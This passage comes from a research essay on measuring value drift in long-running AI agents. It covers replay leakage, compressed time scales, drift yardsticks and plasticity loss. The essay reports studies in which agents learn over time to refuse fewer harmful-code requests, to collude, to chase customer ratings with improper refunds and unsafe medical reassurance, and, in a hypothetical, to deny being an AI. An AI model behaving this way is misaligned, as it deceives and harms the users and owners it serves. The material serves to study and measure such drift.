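| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Whether a patient dies in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

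The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where the score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, though the paper's abstract gives 20%. Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, many of them meant to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

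These drops are a poor guide to how much a typical year matters, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets in which performance fell substantially. Choosing replay material for an agent by looking for dramatic months would create the same problem. Performance also didn't decline steadily with time. Models did better on yearbook photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, even though the later photographs were further from the training period.

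An experiment could replay news, customer emails, policy revisions and release notes from the same months. This would preserve the connections between them, such as a tariff that appears first in the news, then in suppliers' prices and then in customers' complaints. Mixing two artificial sources would usually lose these connections. But recorded customers can't react to what the agent does, so a simulator has to fill in their reactions, as MerchantBench does when the agent changes a price.

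The main danger is leakage, in which the agent has information from later in the replay, and this can come from the base model. A model trained on text up to early 2026 has already learned how 2025 ended, so in a replay of 2025 it might order stock before a shortage that nobody could have foreseen. Dai and colleagues found that models answered news questions better when the events fell within their training period, so some apparent forecasting skill in a replay may be memory.

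In research on values, leakage would probably hide change. Suppose that during 2025 customers came to expect an AI shopkeeper to say it is an AI. A model trained on text from early 2026 might do this from the first simulated day. Because it would have nothing to adapt to, a researcher might conclude that agents' conduct stays stable when norms change.

The search tool can also leak later information. An agent that searches today's web during a replay of last March will find articles about April. Limiting the search to pages published before a given date helps, but websites edit old pages, and a search engine may rank a page highly because later events made it popular. A saved archive of pages as they were at the time would be safer, provided the tool that searches it doesn't use newer information either.

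Researchers can test for leakage from the model by asking it, without any tools, about events from later in the replay. Surprising events work best, because a model could correctly predict an ordinary one without knowing about it.

Using only material from after the training cutoff avoids this kind of leakage, but leaves little time for experiments. If a model's training text ends six months before its release, researchers must wait until six months after release for a full year of later material. If the developer retires the model fourteen months after release, as Anthropic plans to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they will have about eight months to run replays of a full year. The model may also doubt the material because it is unfamiliar, as Gemini 3 did with real news.

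### The problem of scale

None of the four methods determines how much should change between steps. A run with as many steps as the period it represents can match the real world's change per step. If it has fewer, the researcher can match either the total change or the change per step, but not both.

The earlier example of an agent that averages its recent observations illustrates this drawback. Suppose a real period has 1,000 steps, the quantity moves by 0.01 per step, and the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1. The best memory length is then about 27 steps. The table compares this period with a run of 100 steps.

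| Run | Steps | Change per step | Total change | Best memory length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real period | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 27 steps |
| Short run with the same total change | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 steps |
| Short run with the same change per step | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 27 steps |
| All the steps, run faster | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 27 steps |

If the short run keeps the same total change as real use, the best memory length falls by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. A researcher might then reject a memory design that keeps the last 27 notes, even though it would work best in real use.

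If a short experiment keeps the real change per step, the best memory length is the same as in the real setting, but forgetting hardly seems to matter. An agent that never discarded an observation would have an expected squared error of about 0.26 at the end of the short run, compared with about 25 after the real period.

Chen and colleagues also ran CEO-Bench for 50 days instead of 500, which kept the amount of change per day roughly the same but reduced the total. No model ended the short run with more money than it started with. But even in the best 500-day run, the agent's cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was spending on growth that paid off later. Results from a 50-day run are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would handle 500 days.

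For quantities such as sales, a researcher can reduce the problem by putting more information into each step. Suppose each of the 100 steps reports the average of ten real observations. The noise then falls by a factor of √10, to about 0.32, and the best memory length is about 2.7 steps, which represent 27 real ones. The agent's error is the same as in the real period, but the agent makes only a tenth as many decisions and has a tenth as many chances to write notes. Averages also can't replace ten arguments with suppliers, and experiences like those may be what affects an agent's values.

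Running every step faster preserves both the total change and the change per step. This is affordable for an agent that does little each day. The best 500-day CEO-Bench runs by Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $265 and $348 in model fees. An agent that handles 500 requests a day would have to process more than 180,000 to cover a full year, so a researcher with a small budget would have to distort either the total change or the change per step.

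### A schedule for one simulated year

Suppose a shop's agent handles 200 sessions a month, or about 46 a week. A run of 2,400 sessions then includes every session in a year, and the researcher saves time only by cutting the wait between sessions. The agent keeps notes, uses ten MCP servers and starts on 1 January.

The simulation's server failure rate is based on Liu and colleagues' measurements, which amount to a net loss of about 3% of working servers a week. Every 46 sessions represent a week, so each server has a 3% chance of failing over that period.

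Without replacements, only about two of the ten servers would still work at the end of the year. A real owner would replace the failed ones, so the schedule includes replacements. Each new server does the same job through tools with different names and descriptions, which a system like ProEvolve could write. With ten servers always in use, about 16 fail during the year, or one every 150 sessions on average.

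| Sessions | Simulated date | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 46 | Weekly | Each server has a 3% chance of failing, and the owner replaces it at once | Three months of tests on public servers |
| After 1,000 | Start of June | The agent must now identify itself as an AI to every new customer | Invented |
| 1,300 to 1,900 | Mid-July to mid-October | Newcomers' share of sessions rises from 22% to 38% | Size borrowed from ChatGPT, timing invented |
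| After 2,000 | Start of November | A new base model takes over the notes | Retirement schedule of a real model |

The mix of users follows the S-shaped curve:

newcomers' share = 20% + 20% × f(t), with p = 1,600 and w = 600.

Newcomers account for 20% of sessions at the start and nearly 40% at the end. This 20-point rise equals the one-year shift between work and other messages on ChatGPT, though nobody has measured how fast a small shop's customers change. The newcomers' share has already reached 39% when the model is swapped, so the two changes barely overlap. Before session 1,000, only the servers change noticeably.

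The swap date is based on the assumption that the agent starts on a four-month-old model and that the developer retires the model fourteen months after release. A researcher could instead pick the date at random, since owners also replace models by choice.

The constant failure rate is a weak assumption because Liu and colleagues measured only twelve weeks, and the schedule extends their result to 52. The servers most likely to break probably break first, which would lower the rate over the year. At 1.5% a week, which might suit a business that chooses its servers carefully, there would be about eight failures instead of 16. Running the experiment at both rates would show whether the result depends on this assumption.

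The schedule also assumes that servers fail independently, but one change to a shared standard could break several at once. It includes only one new rule and leaves out changes in the news and in what customers expect. The researcher should draw all the random failures before the run and save the list, so every agent loses the same servers in the same sessions.

Finally, these numbers fit only an agent with about 2,400 sessions a year. For an agent with 24,000, the same run would keep the total change, but ten times as much would change per session as in reality. The main shift in users would take 600 sessions instead of 6,000, and the best memory length for a steadily drifting quantity would be less than a quarter of its real value.

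## How can a change in the agent's values be told apart from a change in its world?

Suppose a researcher runs the simulated year described above, and the shop's agent breaks a rule in 2% of January's sessions and 12% of December's. By December the agent has completed nearly 2,400 sessions, and it has new servers, a new disclosure rule, a different base model and more newcomers among its customers. Any of these changes could have raised the rate. In a frozen world only the agent's experience grows, so the cause is much easier to find. Two groups of researchers have used frozen worlds to show that experience alone can make an agent behave worse.

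### Conduct that got worse in a frozen world

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave language models mathematics problems that they could solve with or without a tool. Using the tool was more accurate but took 0.7 points off the score, while reasoning without it took off 0.2. A right answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than about 42 on a simple one.

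A model first solved up to five simple problems, keeping a record of its choices and rewards, and was then given the hard ones. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to use the tool, one with pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) and the other with rewards (GRPO). The table gives percentages on the hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use after five simple problems | Right answers, no history | Right answers after five simple problems |
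|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |

All these percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems. If the test had that many, the untrained Qwen model got only seven fewer right after its history, which could be chance. The two trained versions got 21 and 22 fewer right and ended up scoring below the untrained one.

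I hesitate to call this value drift. The models correctly learned that simple problems don't need the tool, but they applied that lesson too widely, much as the tool shop's agent did with its note about safety warnings. The history was also very short.

Another of their tests, which comes closer to measuring conduct, had eight agents running on Qwen3-8B each decide whether to collude over three rounds. Colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents who stayed out kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion spread over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, agents colluded less after early failures, and the rate often fell to nearly zero.

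Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but one of their results is more encouraging. In a six-round bargaining game, agents trained for their roles with DPO broke those roles at a consistently low rate, while GPT-4.1-mini broke its role more often as the rounds went on.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents with a memory of past work. A coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so the added text may have lowered refusals whatever it contained.

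They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent whose reassurances had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past ratings ahead of the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memories. Because the researchers invented the histories, these figures don't measure how often an agent would build up such a history itself, as with the drifted trading records.

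In a longer run, a customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated requests, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request some time after round 50, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

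Neither group changed the payoffs, the rules or the base model during these tests. Agents' conduct can therefore get worse even when their world stays the same. But when the world does change, the owner may want the agent's conduct to change too.

### What to compare the agent with

The obvious approach is to compare the agent with its own early behavior. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and combines 12 measures of stability into an index between 0 and 1. Answer consistency makes up 30% of the index, tool use 25%, coordination with other agents 25%, and a group that includes errors and human interventions 20%. Rath considers the agent to have drifted if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows of 50 interactions.

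Now suppose the shop's wholesaler replaces its ordering tool, and the agent correctly switches to the new one. If its score for tool use falls to 0.10 and every other group stays at 0.95, the index is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74.

The index would report drift for as long as the agent kept using the right tool. Rath's results, which include a 42% fall in task success, come from simulated workflows, not running agents, so they are not evidence of how common drift is.

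Another possibility is to compare the agent with a copy that runs on the same base model in today's world, with the same instructions but no memory. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used this kind of comparison for image classifiers. They kept adding new classes of image, which makes the task harder, so accuracy would fall even for a network that learned well. To remove that effect, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by 100.

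A copy of the agent without its memory lacks the useful notes as well as the harmful ones, so it may break rules it doesn't know about and make the experienced agent look better than it is. The copy also uses the same base model, so comparing the two can't detect a change caused by a model swap.

The third yardstick is the current rules. They work well for return periods and disclosure, but they don't cover unwritten norms. For those, somebody has to decide whose values count, and from what date.

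Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this problem at Google DeepMind. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate M of the person's values V and updates it at every step:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V,

where λ is the speed at which the assistant learns. Suppose V moves by v at every step in the same direction. The gap V − M settles at v/λ, because only then does M also move by v. With v = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the assistant is always 0.2 behind. It has been trying to match the person the whole time, and a researcher who measured the distance alone would call it slightly misaligned forever. In a frozen world the gap shrinks to nothing.

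Tomašev and colleagues conclude that tying an AI firmly to people's past values risks locking those values in, although their evidence is a simulation without language models. They cite the philosopher Pettigrew, who argues that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted mixture of past, present and expected future values. In those terms, comparing an agent with how it was on day one gives all the weight to past values, and comparing it with current rules gives all the weight to present ones. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that resisting a change in society can be morally necessary, so an agent that lags behind a new norm is not automatically worse.

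The next table applies the three yardsticks to the shop where the agent must start identifying itself as an AI in June. Each entry shows whether the comparison would reveal a difference.

| What happened | Day one | Copy without memory | Current rules | Value drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns the June rule and follows it | Yes | No | No | No |
| An outdated note keeps the agent to its old practice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
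| The agent starts to deny being an AI when asked, because denials have gone well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The new base model denies it, whatever the notes contain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but not from experience |
| The agent grows curt with customers, which no rule forbids | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |

Each yardstick gives the wrong answer for at least one row. But no two rows have the same pattern of answers, so a researcher who used all three yardsticks could tell these cases apart. Real cases will be harder to separate, since an agent can have an outdated note and a worse attitude at once. The researcher also has to keep the mix of customers constant, because new customers alone can raise the rate of bad advice.

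### Varying the memory and the world separately

A cleaner approach is to build the comparison into the experiment by running the agent in four conditions. The world either stays frozen or follows the year's schedule, and the agent either keeps its notes or loses them after every session. Agents in the changing world meet the same events on the same days, including the model swap, and all agents can read the current rules. The invented numbers below show the share of sessions in which the agent breaks a rule in force at the time.

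| World | Memory reset | Memory kept | Added by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Moving | 4% | 12% | 8 points |

If the effects of memory and of the moving world simply added up, the last agent would break a rule in 2 + 3 + 2 = 7% of sessions. The remaining 5 points are the interaction:

(12 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 5.

Memory adds 3 points in a frozen world and 8 in a changing one. The extra 5 points appear only when an agent carries its notes through a changing world, so a researcher who ran only the frozen conditions would miss them.

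The size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. Memory multiplies the violation rate by 2.5 in the frozen world and by 3 in the moving one, which looks like nearly the same effect. The percentage points matter more to the shop's customers. Over 2,400 sessions, memory adds 72 violations in the frozen world (3 points) and 192 in the moving one (8 points).

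The interaction also doesn't show that the agent's values drifted further in the moving world, because some of the 5 points may come from outdated notes. A fifth condition could check this. The agent keeps its notes in the moving world, but before each session it gets a list of every rule and tool that has changed since the first day. If its rate is 7%, outdated beliefs account for 5 of the 8 points, and the remaining 3 match the frozen world. The frozen run would then have badly underestimated the violations but measured the drift in values about right.

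Reminders can change conduct in other ways too. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models trade in a simulated market under a standing instruction, such as preserving capital. Some agents reread their main instruction at every step. In a flat market with no useful signals, this consistently helped cautious agents and made aggressive ones do worse. The researchers also tried repeating regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same place, and the results suggest that the reminder's content mattered more than its position. Both a fifth condition for the shop and the test of the coding agent's strategies would need the same kind of control.

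The number of runs matters more than the number of sessions. Shao and colleagues traced their agent's collapse to a single refund, so another run of the same agent might have stayed stable. Suppose the 12% is an average over many runs, of which four-fifths stay at 4% and one-fifth collapse to 44%. A researcher who did only five runs would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no collapse and concluding that memory did no harm. Thousands of sessions from one run wouldn't help, because they share one history.

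### Does freezing the world hide drift or exaggerate it?

A frozen world is likely to hide drift because notes can't go stale in it and no new model inherits an old one's habits or drifted goal, the kind of inheritance Menon and colleagues observed. Changes in norms are especially hard for an agent to notice. Yin and Du distinguish explicit drift, where an action visibly gives a different result, from implicit drift, where the result looks much the same but its consequences have changed. For example, a customer may react to an evasive answer in June just as customers did in March, although such an answer now breaks a rule.

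Automatic forgetting may not help with such notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* includes a rule that weights each memory by

w = e^(−(Δ/η)^κ),

where Δ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the decay. The agent archives memories whose weight falls too low. But an agent that consults its note on disclosure every day keeps Δ at one day or less. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, the weight never drops below 0.97, however wrong the note has become.

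A changing world also gives the agent more reasons to revise its notes, and each revision could teach it a bad lesson. If each revision has a 1% chance of doing lasting harm, the chance of at least one harmful revision is about 10% after ten revisions and 63% after a hundred. Small changes can also go undetected. An owner who compares the agent with last month's version and ignores differences under 2 points will never flag a rise of 1 point a month, though it adds up to 12 points in a year.

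Shao and colleagues found some evidence that harm from repeated modification can build up. Two small models' safety scores declined gradually over 200 steps of training themselves on tasks the models had invented. In a related model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

This may not carry over to an agent with notes, for at least two reasons. Self-training changes a model's weights, whereas an owner can delete notes, and the models in the 40 invented cases behaved safely without notes. The changes also don't have to go in the same direction. Twelve monthly changes of 1 point, each equally likely to be up or down, typically produce a net change of about 3.5 points. They would add up to 12 only if something kept pushing in one direction, such as customers who reward every refund.

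That kind of constant push is the main reason to think that frozen worlds exaggerate drift. Han and colleagues gave their models up to five simple problems in a row, without a hard one that would show why the tool was useful. No shop owner checked the accounts when a simulated customer gave a high rating for an unreasonable refund. Real agents meet more varied pressures, and people sometimes correct them. A scandal, a new manager, an audit or a revised policy could interrupt a bad habit that would keep growing for a year in a simulation.

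Even a small intervention can partly correct the agent. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the share of unsafe choices in the invented cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Both rates were still much worse than without memory, so an occasional reminder from a manager would probably not be enough.

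The collusion game suggests that a frozen run can either understate or overstate collusion, depending on the order of events. Suppose the number of colluders needed rises from four to eight partway through a year. By then all eight agents may be colluding, as they were by the third round in one run that Han and colleagues describe, so collusion would still succeed. A frozen run with the threshold at eight throughout would have found almost no collusion and understated the problem. If the threshold instead falls from eight to four, the agents have already learned that collusion fails, so few of them may try it again. A frozen run at four would find widespread collusion and overstate the problem. Nobody has run either sequence, but both outcomes follow from the payoffs if the agents keep learning from results as they did in the experiment.

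### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A similar question arises about a different kind of slow decline in neural networks. Dohare and colleagues found that standard networks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, if they are trained for long enough. In one test, a network learned to tell apart two classes of image, then two others, and so on. The networks reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th many did no better than a simple linear model, even though the tasks had not become harder.

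The same paper shows that such a result doesn't always require a changing world. The researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk while changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the researchers kept the friction constant, the algorithm's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every time.

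When a robot learns by acting, its data changes as its walk changes, even if the floor stays the same. Similarly, a shop agent's notes change how it treats customers, and their replies go into its later notes, so its experience changes even when its world does not.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) points out that most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next. The researchers varied the size of the switch. In one test, a network learned to match images of handwritten digits with random labels, which changed from task to task. With abrupt changes, its accuracy dropped sharply after 20 tasks. When the researchers blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Steps of 50% helped, but not enough. In one comparison, even the network trained with gradual changes lost a little plasticity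 after 35 tasks.

An accelerated experiment that compresses a year of change into a few sessions could go wrong in the same way and produce a decline that slower, real change would not. The results from the half of the four-way design in which the world changes therefore depend on how realistic the pace is. If the 12% came from a run with a tenth of the real number of sessions, some of the 5-point interaction might be due to the faster pace.

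The mechanism of plasticity loss is still disputed. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports disagreement about whether changes in the inputs or in the right answers do more damage, which is roughly the distinction between virtual and real drift. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes the loss to excessive decay in the effective learning rate, the size of the network's updates relative to its weights, and finds that raising the rate again helps. If so, part of the cause is inside the learner, and a changing world mainly exposes it. Agents with fixed weights can't lose plasticity this way, so the parallel only concerns the design of experiments.

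### Experiments that come close

A brief search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that measured an agent's values or conduct while varying both whether the world was frozen or changing and whether the agent's memory was kept or reset. One may exist, and several recent experiments cover parts of this design.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the condition in which the world changes and agents have memory. It ran five simulated towns for 15 real days, with live New York weather, news and internet access. Agents had a log of events, diaries and records of their relationships, and they could make laws by a 70% vote. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. Agents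 running the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in the single-model town.

Only the models differed between the towns, so the results can't show what the news or the agents' memories contributed. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the live signals make it impossible to attribute long-term behavior cleanly to one internal cause, but they note that researchers can switch those signals off. A town with recorded news, a town without news, and a version of each in which the agents lose their memories every night would cover all four combinations of news and memory. Each would need several runs, since one bad week can make a town collapse.

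FinPersona-Bench measures agents' behavior in a changing world without memory. Safder and colleagues ran markets that crashed, formed bubbles or stayed flat, and checked how far agents strayed from their instructions. In the flat market, a cautious agent's target was to hold only cash. In the crash, the gap between agents that read their instruction once and those that read it at every step was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter as in the first. Safder and colleagues attribute this to the instruction losing influence as market information accumulates.

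However, they describe the baseline agent as stateless, so at each step it saw only its instructions and the current observation, and accumulated messages can't have distracted it. The portfolio does carry over, and an agent that buys slightly too much stock every day will move further from its target each day while making the same mistake. A record of its holdings would look like drift, although the way it makes decisions had not changed.

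*ReLiveGym* (2026) has the kind of world the design needs. Agents on eight base models act occasionally over simulated weeks of replayed news, market data and social media posts. The researchers found that the best way for an agent to decide when to act varied with the task and sometimes with the model. They scored task performance, so an agent that succeeded by misleading people could still score well. *MicroVerse* tracks agents' edits to their own identity profiles. Combining the two would still not measure conduct, because an agent can keep describing itself as honest while its emails to suppliers become less honest.
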